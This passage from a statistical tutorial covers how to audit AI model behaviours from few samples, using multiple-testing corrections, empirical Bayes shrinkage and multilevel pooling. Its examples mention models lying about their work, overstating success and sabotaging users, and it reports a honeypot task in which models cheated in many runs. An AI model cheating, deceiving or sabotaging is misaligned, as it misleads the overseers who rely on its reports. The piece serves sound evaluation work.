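| No correction, 5% | 2 | 62 | 8 |
| Bonferroni or Holm, 5% | 4 | 12 | 0.004 |
| BH, 10% | 3 | 32 | 0.2 |
| BH, 15% | 2 | 62 | 8 |
| BH with mid-p-values, 10% | 2 | 62 | 8 |
| BH, 10%, with 20 samples per behaviour | 3 | 79 | 2 |

### Tests that cannot succeed

If a behaviour is fairly common even in an acceptable model, ten samples may be too few for any result to pass. The smallest p-value that n samples can give is p₀ⁿ, where p₀ is the propensity under the null hypothesis, and it takes a hit in every sample to get it. Passing Bonferroni is therefore possible only if

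n ≥ log(m/α) / log(1/p₀).

With a Bonferroni correction for 2,000 tests at an overall 5% level, a test needs at least 3 samples to reach significance if the null rate is 1%, 7 if it is 20% and 16 if it is 50%, even when every sample shows the behaviour.

A 20% null rate might suit a minor fault such as needless hedging. With five samples, five hits out of five have a p-value of 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, which is more than ten times Bonferroni's threshold, so the audit could not flag the model even if it hedged every time. BH at 10% is slightly less strict and would flag this result if at least seven behaviours had p-values that low.

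When a judge compares two models' answers and picks the more flattering one, the natural null hypothesis is that each model has a 50% chance of being picked. Under that null, the probability that a given model is picked ten times out of ten is about 0.001. Across 1,900 such sets of ten, about two would produce this seemingly conclusive result by chance.

A better test could not avoid this problem entirely. Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin (2013), in *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression*, studied a version of it that amounts to tossing m coins a few times each and testing whether all of them are fair or a few are biased. This is easier than identifying the biased coins. They proved that if the number of biased coins is well below the square root of m, and the number of tosses per coin grows more slowly than log m, then as m grows, the false positive and false negative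 rates of any test add up to at least 100% in the limit, which is no better than guessing. This holds even if the biased coins always land heads.

If 2,000 fair coins are tossed five times each, about 62 will land heads every time, with a standard deviation of about 8. Replacing ten of the coins with two-headed ones raises the expected number to about 72, which is still within the range of chance variation. Even an auditor who knew that ten coins were two-headed could not tell from these tosses which ten they were.

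The theorem concerns a limit, so it doesn't give an exact minimum for 2,000 behaviours. It also covers only a 50% null and rare signals. The square root of 2,000 is about 45, so the example's 100 concerning behaviours are too many to count as rare in this sense. Detection is much easier for conduct that should almost never occur, because even a few hits are hard to explain by chance.

### When behaviours are related

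The short proof for BH assumed independent tests, but behaviours in an audit often share transcripts. A run in which the model lies about its work may count as a hit for both deception and overstating success. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proves that BH keeps its guarantee under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, this means that a high result on a benign test must never make high results on the others less likely. The proof also covers discrete data.

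Some behaviours exclude each other, however. A model can't both refuse a request outright and carry it out with a warning, so a hit for one rules out a hit for the other in the same run. For such cases Benjamini and Yekutieli give a correction that is valid under any dependence. It replaces q with

q / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m).

For 2,000 tests the sum is 8.2, so a q of 10% becomes 1.2%. In the example, this stricter level loses almost no detections. Behaviours with three hits now qualify if at least 19 behaviours have that many, and the average audit has 32. The same gap between possible p-values that makes BH miss so much also means the threshold can drop this far and usually still include behaviours with three hits.

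Dependence also affects how much the number of false flags varies from audit to audit, which the FDR does not measure. If the benign behaviours came in groups of ten that always scored alike, the two-hit rule would still produce eight false flags on average, but 44% of audits would have none and the rest would have at least ten.

### What counts as one family of tests

Every correction depends on the number of tests, m, and auditors have some freedom in deciding which tests to count. The set of tests that a correction covers is called a family. Suppose the auditor divides the example audit into 20 topics of 100 behaviours and applies Bonferroni at 5% within each. The threshold rises to 0.0005, three hits are enough to flag a behaviour, and the auditor finds 32 concerning behaviours instead of 12. The chance of a false flag somewhere in the audit also rises, from 0.4% to about 20%.

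Such divisions weaken FDR control less. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that controlling the FDR separately in several families also controls it overall, as long as the families are large and do not consist entirely of true null hypotheses. Division can even help, for example if the 100 concerning behaviours all belonged to two of the 20 topics, 50 in each. BH at 10% within topics would then require only two hits in those two topics and, nearly always, three elsewhere. It would find 62 concerning behaviours with fewer than one false flag on average. The auditor must choose the topics before seeing the results, because trying several divisions and keeping the one with the most flags would reintroduce the multiple-comparisons problem.

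*Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choices matter on real data. The researchers instructed eight models to adopt one of 13 styles, such as "friendly" or "professional". A judge model then compared the replies with neutral ones to see whether the instruction had also changed the other 12 traits. With two kinds of conversation, this gave 16 sets of 156 tests, or 2,496 in total. Each test used 100 opening messages with five replies to each. Because replies to the same message are not independent, they averaged the five replies before testing.

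Without correction, 1,798 of the 2,496 tests were significant at 5%. After Holm's correction, 1,400 remained, and after Bonferroni's, 1,347. Holm's correction kept 53 more findings than Bonferroni's because so many of the tests had strong results. In the example audit, both corrections kept the same number.

Cho and colleagues treated each set of 156 tests as its own family, so the 5% limit on the chance of any false finding applies to each set separately. If the sets were independent and each had the full 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one across all sixteen would be 56%. Correcting for all 2,496 tests at once would have made Bonferroni's threshold sixteen times stricter.

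Most of the 398 findings that Holm removed were probably real. If none of the 2,496 effects were real, about 125 tests would be significant at 5% by chance. That is 7% of the 1,798 findings on the uncorrected list, so by BH's reasoning that list already had an FDR below 10%. The rate was that low because most of the style effects exist and each test used hundreds of replies. One of the removed findings was that telling Llama 3.1 8B to be professional made it less friendly, with a p-value of 0.0025 before correction and 0.39 after Bonferroni's. Cho and colleagues warn that failing the correction is not evidence of no effect, and that passing it does not make an effect large or important.

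Researchers also disagree about whether to count tests that they don't report. In *evalci*, a paper on a software library for comparing models, Chandrahas (2026) argues that they should. He took the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and applied Holm's correction to all 36 possible pairs, although he was interested only in the eight adjacent pairs in the ranking. Three of the eight gaps were not significant. Results for individual questions weren't public, so he couldn't use a test that matched the models question by question, which might have confirmed more of the gaps. The principle is sound for audits too, so someone who tests 2,000 behaviours and writes about 50 has to correct for all 2,000.

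In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models gave different advice to users whose Chilean names suggested a different gender or social class. They corrected over a narrower set of tests, controlling the FDR within each comparison of word use but not jointly across models, subject areas and measures. They therefore call the patterns across subject areas, such as the consistent differences in career advice, descriptive evidence. This is a reasonable compromise if readers can see which claims the correction covers. These corrections assume a list of tests fixed in advance, so auditors who choose new tests as results come in need other tools, such as e-values.

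### Choosing which error to control

Controlling the family-wise error rate makes sense when one false flag would make the whole conclusion wrong. For example, if a developer has promised to halt a release over any confirmed case of sabotage, a single false flag could halt it needlessly, so Bonferroni's four-hit threshold is defensible. But that threshold leaves 88 of the 100 concerning behaviours unreported, so an auditor who uses it shouldn't present a short list of flags as evidence that the model is safe.

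Most audits produce a list of problems for engineers to investigate, and one false entry doesn't invalidate the others. This is the argument for controlling the false discovery rate (FDR). One of Benjamini and Hochberg's examples is drug screening, where researchers want as many candidate chemicals as possible but would waste effort on too many false leads.

It is often clearer to weigh false flags against misses directly. *Asymptotic Bayes Optimality Under Sparsity of the Gavrilov-Benjamini-Sarkar Step-Down Testing Procedure* (2026) describes a standard way to do this, which is to set one penalty for each false flag and another for each miss, and add them up. In the example, lowering the threshold from three hits to two is worthwhile unless the penalty for a false flag is nearly four times the penalty for a miss. Lowering it again, to one hit, is worthwhile only if the penalty for a miss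 is more than about six times the penalty for a false flag.

When a behaviour is serious and easy to retest, missing it may well be worse than following up a false alarm. An auditor could then retest all 271 behaviours with at least one hit and apply the correction only to the new samples. Twenty new samples of each would take 5,420 runs, about a quarter of the original audit, and would cover 89 of the 100 concerning behaviours. Some Bayesian statisticians object to corrections more generally, arguing that a model that estimates all the behaviours together already pulls extreme results toward the average.

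Benjamini and Hochberg's worry about false leads still applies, since about two-thirds of the reruns would go to harmless behaviours. BH is the better filter if each rerun is a long agent task whose transcript someone has to read, but it discards too much if the reruns are short chats with an automated judge. In either case, a behaviour on an uncorrected list is only a candidate for further testing.

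## How can the other behaviours improve an estimate made from ten samples?

The results for the whole list can also improve the estimate for each behaviour on it. Since most behaviours in the example audit show no hits, an observed rate of 20% is more likely to be too high than too low. Shrinkage moves noisy estimates towards the rates observed for similar behaviours, and moves the noisiest estimates furthest. In the example, it lowers the estimate for a behaviour with two hits in ten from 20% to about 11% or 16%, depending on the method.

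### Why the observed rates of flagged behaviours are too high

Suppose the auditor flags every behaviour with two or more hits and publishes its observed rate. The 70 or so flagged behaviours have an average observed rate of 27%, but their true propensities average 18%. A behaviour is more likely to reach two hits if chance has raised its count, so the flagged list overrepresents behaviours whose observed rates are too high. If the developer then made a change that had no effect and retested those behaviours, their average observed rate would fall from 27% to 18%, and the change would appear to have worked.

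The simplest remedy is to pull every observed rate towards the average of the list. If x is a behaviour's observed rate and μ is the average, the new estimate is

μ + w(x − μ).

A weight w of 1 keeps the observed rate, and a weight of 0 replaces it with the average. Two kinds of error now compete. Sampling noise with variance V contributes w²V, which shrinks as w falls. But a lower w also removes some of the real differences between behaviours. If the true propensities have variance A, this contributes (1 − w)²A. The sum of the two is smallest when

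w = A / (A + V),

which is the variance between behaviours divided by that variance plus the sampling variance.

In the example, A is 0.00171 and V averages 0.00174, so w is 0.496. Every estimate moves about halfway to the overall average of 1.95%, which halves the expected squared error.

An auditor doesn't know A but can estimate it. The observed rates vary for both reasons, so their variance is A + V, or about 0.00346. The average of x(1 − x)/(n − 1) over all behaviours estimates V, and subtracting this from the variance of the observed rates gives an estimate of A. If that estimate is negative, the auditor sets it to zero and gives every behaviour the same estimated rate.

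*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applied this method to human ratings of AI answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Raters use such a scale differently, so Raj fitted a separate line for each of 1,394 people, relating a reward model's score to that person's ratings. Raj then shrank these lines towards the average line. Compared with a single line for everyone, the shrunken lines reduced prediction error by 8.6%, while separate lines without shrinkage reduced it by 7.0%. Shrinkage therefore added only a little, although it improved on the separate lines for 77% of raters.

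### Stein's theorem and the baseball players

The weight formula shows that the right amount of shrinkage helps. In 1961, James and Stein proved the stronger result that a suitable weight calculated from the data reduces the expected total error whatever the true values are.

The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a short proof. Take N unknown quantities and measure each once, with independent, normally distributed noise of variance 1. Let Q be the sum of the squared measurements. The James–Stein estimate multiplies each measurement by

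1 − (N − 2)/Q.

If the true values vary around zero with variance A, then (N − 2)/Q is an unbiased estimate of 1/(A + 1), the share of the variance that is noise. The multiplier is therefore an estimate of the ideal weight. The unshrunk measurements have an expected total squared error of N. For the James–Stein estimates it is

N − E[(N − 2)²/Q],

where E means the expected value. The subtracted term is positive for any true values as long as N is at least 3. Shrinking towards the average of the measurements instead of zero requires at least 4.

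The guarantee holds even when the quantities are unrelated, but the gain is large only when the true values are close together compared with the noise. Otherwise Q is large and the estimates hardly change. Estimating the weight adds little error when the list is long. In the normal model, it increases the error of the ideal weight by a fraction 2/(N × A). With A = 1, the increase is 20% for N = 10 and 0.1% for N = 2,000.

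Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, tested the method on baseball. They used the records of 18 players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season to predict their success rates for the rest of the season. The players averaged 26.5%. From the spread of the early results, Efron and Morris estimated that true ability varied only about half as much as chance did over 45 attempts. That gave each player's own record a weight of 0.209, so each estimate closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between the player's record and the average.

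On the scale they used, the total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the shrunk estimate was closer to the later result for 15 of the 18 players. Thurman Munson had succeeded in 17.8% of his early attempts. Shrinkage raised his estimate to 24.4%, and he later batted 31.6%. Roberto Clemente had started at 40.0%. Shrinkage lowered his estimate to 29.0%, but he finished at 34.6%, so the shrunk estimate was slightly less accurate than his early average.

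Clemente's hits are evidence about how well major-league players bat in general, so they raise the estimate for Munson, another major-league player, even though the two batted independently. In an audit, results for one behaviour can likewise improve the estimates for others, though someone has to decide which behaviours are similar enough for this to work. Models with groups of behaviours address that question.

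### An estimate for hit counts

Stein's theorem assumes normal noise with the same variance for every measurement. Baseball averages over 45 attempts come close enough to meeting this assumption, but ten samples of a behaviour with a 1% propensity give a count of zero about 90% of the time. The beta-binomial model handles such counts directly.

It assumes that the propensities on the list follow a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a density at θ proportional to

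θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1).

The probability of k hits in n samples is proportional to θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the updated distribution is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Its mean is the new estimate:

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

A Beta(a, b) prior acts like a + b extra samples, of which a were hits. The uniform prior that Bowyer and colleagues used is Beta(1, 1), which acts like two extra samples, one of them a hit.

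The empirical Bayes approach is to fit a and b to all the counts on the list instead of choosing them in advance. A Beta distribution with mean μ has variance μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1). Setting this equal to A gives

a + b = μ(1 − μ)/A − 1.

With μ = 0.0195 and A = 0.00171, a + b is 10.15, with a = 0.20 and b = 9.95. This prior has the same effect as adding about ten samples containing 0.2 hits. After two hits in ten samples, the estimate is 2.20/20.15, or 10.9%. The weight on the observed rate is n/(n + a + b), or 0.496, which matches the result of the variance formula.

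Matching moments is quick, but maximum likelihood usually makes better use of the counts. It chooses the a and b that make the observed counts most probable, where the probability of k hits is

C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b)

and B is the Beta function, the constant that makes a Beta density add up to 1. Either way, the later steps treat the fitted prior as if it were known. That is a minor problem with 2,000 behaviours and a serious one with 18.

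When every behaviour has ten samples, shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged, because more hits always mean a higher estimate. When the number of samples varies, shrinkage can change the ranking. A behaviour with one hit in two samples has an observed rate of 50%, and one with eight hits in 40 has a rate of 20%. With the fitted prior, the estimates become 9.9% and 16.3%. Efron and Morris found the same effect in a survey of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate, 29% above expectation, also had one of the least reliable figures. Shrinkage reduced its estimate to 3.5% above expectation and moved it from first place to twelfth.

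### Two groups and the local false discovery rate

A Beta prior spreads propensities smoothly over the whole range. The two-group model instead assumes that the list mixes benign and concerning behaviours, and gives the probability that each behaviour is concerning.

Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, developed this approach for studies that test thousands of genes at once. Let π₀ be the share of benign behaviours, f₀(k) the probability that a benign one gets k hits, and f(k) the probability of k hits for a behaviour drawn from the whole list. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a behaviour with exactly k hits is benign is

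π₀ × f₀(k) / f(k).

Efron calls this the local false discovery rate. In an average run of the example audit, about 8 of the 38 behaviours with exactly two hits are benign, so the rate is 21% and such a behaviour has a 79% probability of being concerning.

The model also gives an estimate of each behaviour's propensity. Of the 38 behaviours with two hits, 8 have a propensity of 1% and 30 have a propensity of 20%, so the estimate for each is the average, 16%.

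| Hits in 10 | Probability of being concerning | Observed rate | Estimate, fitted Beta prior | Estimate, two-group model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 13% | 10% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 79% | 20% | 10.9% | 16.1% |
| 3 | 99% | 30% | 15.9% | 19.8% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 50% | 25.8% | 20.0% |

A behaviour with a single hit has a p-value of 9.6% but an 87% probability of being benign. *Comment* (2008), a response to Efron's paper, argues that the local false discovery rate, rather than the p-value, is the fundamental quantity in large-scale testing.

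Doubling the length of the list without changing its mix of behaviours would leave these probabilities the same, but would make Bonferroni's correction twice as strict. But if only 10 of the 2,000 behaviours were concerning, the probability after two hits would fall from 79% to 27%.

For behaviours that only just meet the threshold, the local rate is higher than the overall FDR of the flagged list. Under the two-hit rule, 11% of all flags are false, but this average includes behaviours with three or more hits, which are almost certainly concerning. Among behaviours with exactly two hits, 21% of the flags are false. In his *Rejoinder* (2008), Efron agrees with a suggestion to choose the list by its overall rate and then grade the entries by their local rates.

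Efron reports only genes with a local false discovery rate of 20% or less, which means the odds that an effect is real must be at least 4 to 1. He admits that this cutoff is subjective. A concerning behaviour is 73 times as likely as a benign one to produce two hits in ten samples, but benign behaviours are 19 times as common. The odds that a behaviour with two hits is concerning are therefore 3.8 to 1, just short of the required 4 to 1.

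An auditor can estimate f(k) by counting how many behaviours have k hits, without assuming anything about the concerning group. If all 2,000 behaviours were benign, about 8.3 would have two hits, but the audit found 38. Dividing 8.3 by 38 gives a cautious estimate that 22% of the behaviours with two hits are benign. The auditor needs to know how often the concerning behaviours occur only when estimating their propensities.

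The auditor can also use the probabilities to estimate how many concerning behaviours the audit has missed. Over the behaviours with no hits or one hit, they add up to about 38, so the auditor can report that about 38 concerning behaviours remain unflagged, but not which ones. Efron found a larger gap between real and flagged effects in a study of 6,033 genes and prostate cancer. He estimated that about 422 genes had real effects, but only 51 met his cutoff. He expected a repeat of the study to produce a list of about 50 genes that barely overlapped with the first.

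### When the prior has the wrong shape

The fitted Beta prior has the same mean and variance as the true propensities in the example, but it lowers the estimate too much after two hits, to 11% instead of 16%, and too little after one hit, to 5.9% instead of 3.5%. These errors arise because a smooth curve cannot represent a list of behaviours in which no propensity lies between 1% and 20%.

Compared with the observed rates, the Beta prior reduces the expected squared error by 50% and the two-group model reduces it by 58%, so the shape of the prior has only a modest effect on total error. The shape matters more for other questions, such as whether a behaviour with no hits so far will appear at least once in 60 further runs. The observed rate implies that it never will. The Beta prior gives a 24% chance, but the true figure for such behaviours is 46%, because even benign behaviours appear occasionally.

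Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) studied predictions of this kind in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. They used 104 sets of results, each from one model on one benchmark of mathematics or science questions, with 80 recorded attempts per question. They kept only a few attempts, fitted a mixture of up to four Beta distributions to the success counts by maximum likelihood, and predicted the results for longer runs. These included the chance of succeeding in every one of 60 attempts and the chance of succeeding at least once, averaged over runs of 1 to 60 attempts.

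With five attempts per question, treating each observed rate as the true one missed the 80-attempt figures by 13 to 15 percentage points on average. The mixture missed by 4.8 and 6.6 points on two sets of mathematics problems, and by 1.4 points on a set of 3,600 science questions.

For runs no longer than the number of attempts observed, a direct formula that counts combinations of the observed successes and failures was more accurate than the mixture in every comparison. On the mathematics collections, even the simple method was more accurate than the mixture. Tironi and colleagues therefore recommend the direct formula whenever there are enough attempts, and the mixture for longer runs. Likewise, an auditor doesn't need a prior to estimate the average hit rate over the whole list, or the share of behaviours that appear within ten runs. These tests concern averages over a benchmark, so they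 support the fitted prior more than the shrunk estimate for any single question.

Allowing several Beta distributions made little difference with so few attempts. The selection rule, which penalises extra parameters, chose a single distribution in 95% of all fits, and in every fit to the science questions with five attempts. A second distribution became common on those questions only from about 35 attempts. This is partly because, with m samples per unit, the distribution of the counts depends only on the first m moments of the prior (its mean, its mean square and so on). A mixture of H Beta distributions has 3H − 1 parameters, so five samples can support at most two distributions and ten samples at most three, however long the list is.

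Auditors can at least check a fitted prior against the observed counts. In the example, the moment-matched Beta prior predicts 54 behaviours with exactly two hits, but the average audit has 38. That count typically varies by about seven by chance, so a gap of 16 is suspicious, though not conclusive in a single audit.

### Screening drugs for side effects

Drug regulators have used shrinkage on long lists of small counts for decades. *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (DuMouchel, 1999) analysed reports of suspected side effects sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its table crossed 1,398 drugs with 952 kinds of adverse event, giving about 1.3 million combinations. Most counts in such tables are zero or one.

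For each combination of drug and event, DuMouchel compared the number of reports with the number expected if the two were unrelated. A rare drug and a rare event may have an expected count of 0.0001, so one report is 10,000 times the expected number. Ranking by this ratio would fill the top of the list with coincidences. He therefore modelled each count with a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of rare events, and set its mean to the expected count multiplied by an unknown true ratio. His prior for the true ratios was a mixture of two gamma distributions, which are flexible curves for positive numbers. He fitted the mixture to the whole table and ranked combinations by their shrunk ratios.

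The FDA's white paper *Data Mining at FDA* describes a later version of this method as routine for drug reports. A single report gets a score close to 1, which means no signal, even when it is 10,000 times the expected number, while 20 reports at 10 times the expected number can be enough for a clear signal. The method detected a link between the 2010–11 Fluzone flu vaccine and fever-related seizures in young children. The FDA treats such signals as hypotheses, and its staff review the individual cases and other data. An auditor has the advantage of knowing how many samples each behaviour received, whereas nobody knows how many patients had a side effect and didn't report it.

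Critics of DuMouchel's prior have focused on its shape. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2025), in *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance for Simultaneous Signal Detection*, plotted the ratios for a group of cholesterol drugs and found a peak near zero, another near 1 and several smaller ones above 1, a shape that the prior's two gamma distributions may not capture. In their simulations, more flexible priors detected signals about as well as existing methods or better, and the clearest improvement was in estimating signal strength. Similarly, in the example audit, the Beta prior and the two-group model rank behaviours identically but give different estimates of their propensities.

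Tan and colleagues could fit more detail because many of their counts were large. rOpenSci's *Introduction to pvEBayes*, a guide to their software, fits a mixture of 18 gamma distributions to only 315 combinations, some with more than a thousand reports each.

### Priors from earlier evaluations

Auditors often know something about a behaviour before they test it, for example that the previous version of the model did it. Efron's formula can take this into account. If earlier evidence gives a behaviour a 50% chance of being concerning, a single hit raises that chance to 75%, compared with 13% when starting from the list's 5%.

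Earlier evaluations could supply such priors, but they don't always help. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, entered a competition to predict whether AI systems would succeed on benchmark questions, given at most 31 known results for the same system and benchmark. They used a Beta prior with a mean taken from 17.7 million public results and a strength of two samples. If m is that mean and s the number of successes among n known results, their prediction is

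(2m + s) / (2 + n).

They scored predictions by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better and a constant guess of 50% scores 0.25. On 79 public test cases, averaged over different numbers of known results, their method scored 0.2003. The same formula with m set to 50% scored 0.1996, so using the millions of earlier results did not improve the predictions. Without any known results, the informed prior scored 0.253, slightly worse than the constant guess.

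This was a weak test of priors for specific models. In 46 of the 79 cases, the model had no usable earlier results, so the method used the average over all models, which was close to 50%. Earlier results for the same model family on the same behaviours should be more informative.

The strength of the prior mattered more. Raising it from 2 samples to 8 worsened the score to 0.209, and raising it to 32 worsened it to 0.229. The fitted prior in the example audit has a strength of ten, which is a reasonable difference because the formula for a + b gives exactly 2 when success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and more when propensities cluster near zero. An auditor therefore shouldn't copy a strength from another kind of evaluation.

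A strong prior from an earlier model can also hide a change in the new one. In peralice's honeypot task, Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. An auditor who gave the Fable 5.1 result the weight of ten samples and then ran Fable 5.2 ten times would, on average, estimate 46% for Fable 5.2 and miss half of the improvement. The same prior would hide half of any increase in cheating.

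### What shrinkage does to the worst behaviour

Stein's theorem is about total error, which can fall even when the error for one unusual case rises sharply. The chapter on the James–Stein estimator simulates ten quantities, nine with true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4.00. Over 1,000 repetitions, shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of all nine ordinary quantities, but the outlier's average squared error rose from 1.08 to 2.04.

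In a safety audit, the outlier may be the most important entry. Suppose one behaviour on the example list had a propensity of 50%. Its observed rate would be right on average, with a typical error of 16 percentage points. With the fitted Beta prior, the average estimate would be 26% and the typical error 25 points. The two-group model would do worse because it caps propensities at 20%, so its estimate would be 20% even after ten hits in ten samples. Both models would correctly flag the behaviour but badly understate how often it happens.

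Efron and Morris proposed a compromise that limits how far any estimate can move from its own data. For the baseball players, one version kept 80% of the theoretical savings from shrinkage. It also cut the largest possible expected error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52, compared with 1 for an unshrunk average. It put Clemente at 35.1%, and his later average was 34.6%. The actual total error for the 18 players was somewhat higher than with full shrinkage, but still about a third of the error without shrinkage.

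Limiting the shrinkage to one standard error would raise the estimate for a behaviour with five hits in ten from 26% to 34%. For severe conduct such as sabotage, even 34% may be too low to act on, and the auditor would do better to run more samples of it. Publishing the number of hits and samples next to each shrunk estimate lets readers see how much of it came from the other behaviours.

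## When does pooling across related behaviours help, and when does it hide a real problem?

Shrinking every estimate towards the average of the whole list ignores what an auditor usually knows about which behaviours are related. A model that exaggerates its success on coding tasks probably exaggerates on research tasks too, but the exaggeration is weak evidence about its political bias. With a multilevel (or hierarchical) statistical model, the auditor groups related behaviours and estimates each one partly from its own data and partly from its group's, which is called partial pooling. This improves estimates when the members of a group resemble each other, but it can hide a serious behaviour in a group that is otherwise harmless.

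### How a multilevel model learns how much to pool

Suppose an auditor tests a behaviour from a particular scenario on a particular target, the AI model under test. A simple multilevel logistic model for the probability p of a hit is

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + G + B + S + M.

The left side is the logit of p, which maps values between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. A propensity of 1% has a logit of −4.6, and one of 20% has a logit of −1.4. On the right, μ is the overall average, G is the difference between the behaviour's group and that average, and B is the difference between the behaviour and its group. S and M are the effects of the scenario and the target. The number of hits in n runs follows a binomial distribution with probability p.

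Each kind of term has a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation σ₁ for groups, σ₂ for behaviours, σ₃ for scenarios and σ₄ for targets. The auditor estimates these four standard deviations from the data along with the model's other parameters, and they determine the amount of pooling. If σ₂ is near zero, behaviours in the same group get nearly identical estimates, but if it is large, each estimate stays close to the behaviour's own hit rate.

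The model estimates σ₂ from how much more the hit counts vary within groups than chance would produce, much as simple shrinkage does without the groups. In a group of benign behaviours with ten samples each, the counts have a variance of 0.099, exactly what chance would produce. In a group that is half benign and half concerning, chance would produce a variance of 0.94 if all the propensities were equal. The actual variance is about 1.75, and the excess is a reason to pool less.

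In a multilevel model, estimates based on small samples move furthest towards the overall average. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, fitted such a model to data from a programme for premature infants at eight sites. When they cut one site's data from 138 children to 30, its estimate moved much closer to the average of all the sites.

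In an audit of several targets, M in the formula above shifts all of a target's behaviours up or down together, so the formula can't represent a target that is safe in general but sabotages its user's work. An auditor who wants to find such exceptions needs to add a term for each combination of target and behaviour.

### What AI evaluators have gained from it

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has released software for fitting hierarchical models. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points per task, where they consider conventional methods unreliable.

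In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The multilevel model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning. The multilevel estimate of overall performance was midway between the two, whereas the plain average over all questions is about 78% because most questions test reasoning.

Luettgau and colleagues note that their intervals are wider than the usual standard errors, and take this as a sign that conventional results are overconfident. But one standard error either side of an estimate gives only about a 68% interval. The ordinary 95% interval for coding is 44% to 50%, almost the same as theirs. Pooling hardly changes anything when there are more than a thousand questions per subject, and is useful mainly when samples are small.

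*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), analyses simulated data and real results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all questions of that kind, which is harder to estimate because the benchmark contains only a sample of them. An audit can likewise estimate a propensity across the scenarios the auditor wrote or across all similar ones.

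For the broader kind of accuracy, multilevel models gave estimates similar to simple averages but with narrower intervals. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, adds that this approach requires more assumptions about the data and a well-specified model, though evaluators can partly check the assumptions.

The statistical models can also separate variation between questions from variation in repeated answers to the same question. On two tasks in one benchmark, a set of language models averaged about 83%. Their results were more consistent on each question, but varied more between questions, when the task was reading simple tables than when it was judging logical arguments. An auditor could use the same method to distinguish a model that always misbehaves in one scenario out of five from one that misbehaves a fifth of the time in every scenario.

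### Two bad groups and one lone behaviour

Suppose the auditor sorts the 2,000 behaviours of the example audit into 20 groups of 100, and the 100 concerning behaviours are split evenly between two of the groups. Each of those two groups produces about 105 hits in its 1,000 samples, while a benign group produces about 10. The auditor can identify the bad groups with near certainty, even though ten samples provide little evidence about any one behaviour.

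A behaviour in a bad group starts with a 50% chance of being concerning. A single hit raises that to 75%, just as it would with a 50% prior from earlier evaluations. Without the groups, the chance after a single hit is 13%.

| Hits in 10 | No groups | Group with 50 concerning behaviours in 100 | Group with 1 concerning behaviour in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 13% | 75% | 3% |
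| 2 | 79% | 99% | 42% |
| 3 | 99% | over 99.9% | 95% |

If the auditor knew the share of concerning behaviours in each group and flagged every behaviour more than 50% likely to be concerning, the audit would find 89 of the 100 concerning behaviours, with about 10 false flags. Without groups, the same rule would find 62, with 8 false flags.

The last column shows what happens when one of the benign groups also contains a single concerning behaviour. That behaviour raises the group's expected number of hits from 10 to 12, but the actual count typically varies by about 3 through chance alone, so the group still looks harmless. After two hits, the estimated probability that the behaviour is concerning is only 42%, compared with 79% without groups. It now needs three hits to be flagged, and the chance of finding it falls from 62% to 32%.

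The 42% also assumes the auditor knows that one behaviour in the group is concerning. In practice the auditor has to estimate the share of concerning behaviours, and with only one in the group, the result depends heavily on the method. In a typical group of this kind, 90 behaviours have no hits, 9 have one and the concerning behaviour has two. Maximum likelihood, applied to this group alone, estimates the share at 0.2%, which lowers the probability that the two-hit behaviour is concerning to 14%. A prior that treats every share as equally likely raises it to 53%.

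Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, derived a formula that connects the grouped and ungrouped results:

P(benign) within a group = P(benign) on the whole list × (group's share of benign cases / group's share of all cases),

where every quantity refers to cases with the same test result. In the example, a behaviour with one hit has an 87% probability of being benign on the whole list. The two bad groups contain 5.3% of the benign behaviours with one hit but 18% of all behaviours with one hit. The formula gives 87% × 5.3/18, or about 25%, which matches the 75% probability of concern.

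Efron's main data were brain scans of six dyslexic and six non-dyslexic children, compared at 15,443 locations. A single analysis with a 10% false discovery rate (FDR) flagged 198 locations, 9 of them in the back half of the brain. Separate analyses of the two halves flagged 281 locations in the front and none in the back. Combining the halves therefore hid some findings in the front and probably produced false ones in the back.

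### Which behaviours belong together

Pooling assumes that the members of a group are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, the auditor has no reason to expect one member to have a higher propensity than another. If there is such a reason, it belongs in the model as a further term or a finer group. For example, in a study with five outcomes, three treatments, two sexes and four racial groups, Gelman and colleagues advise against treating the 120 combinations as exchangeable.

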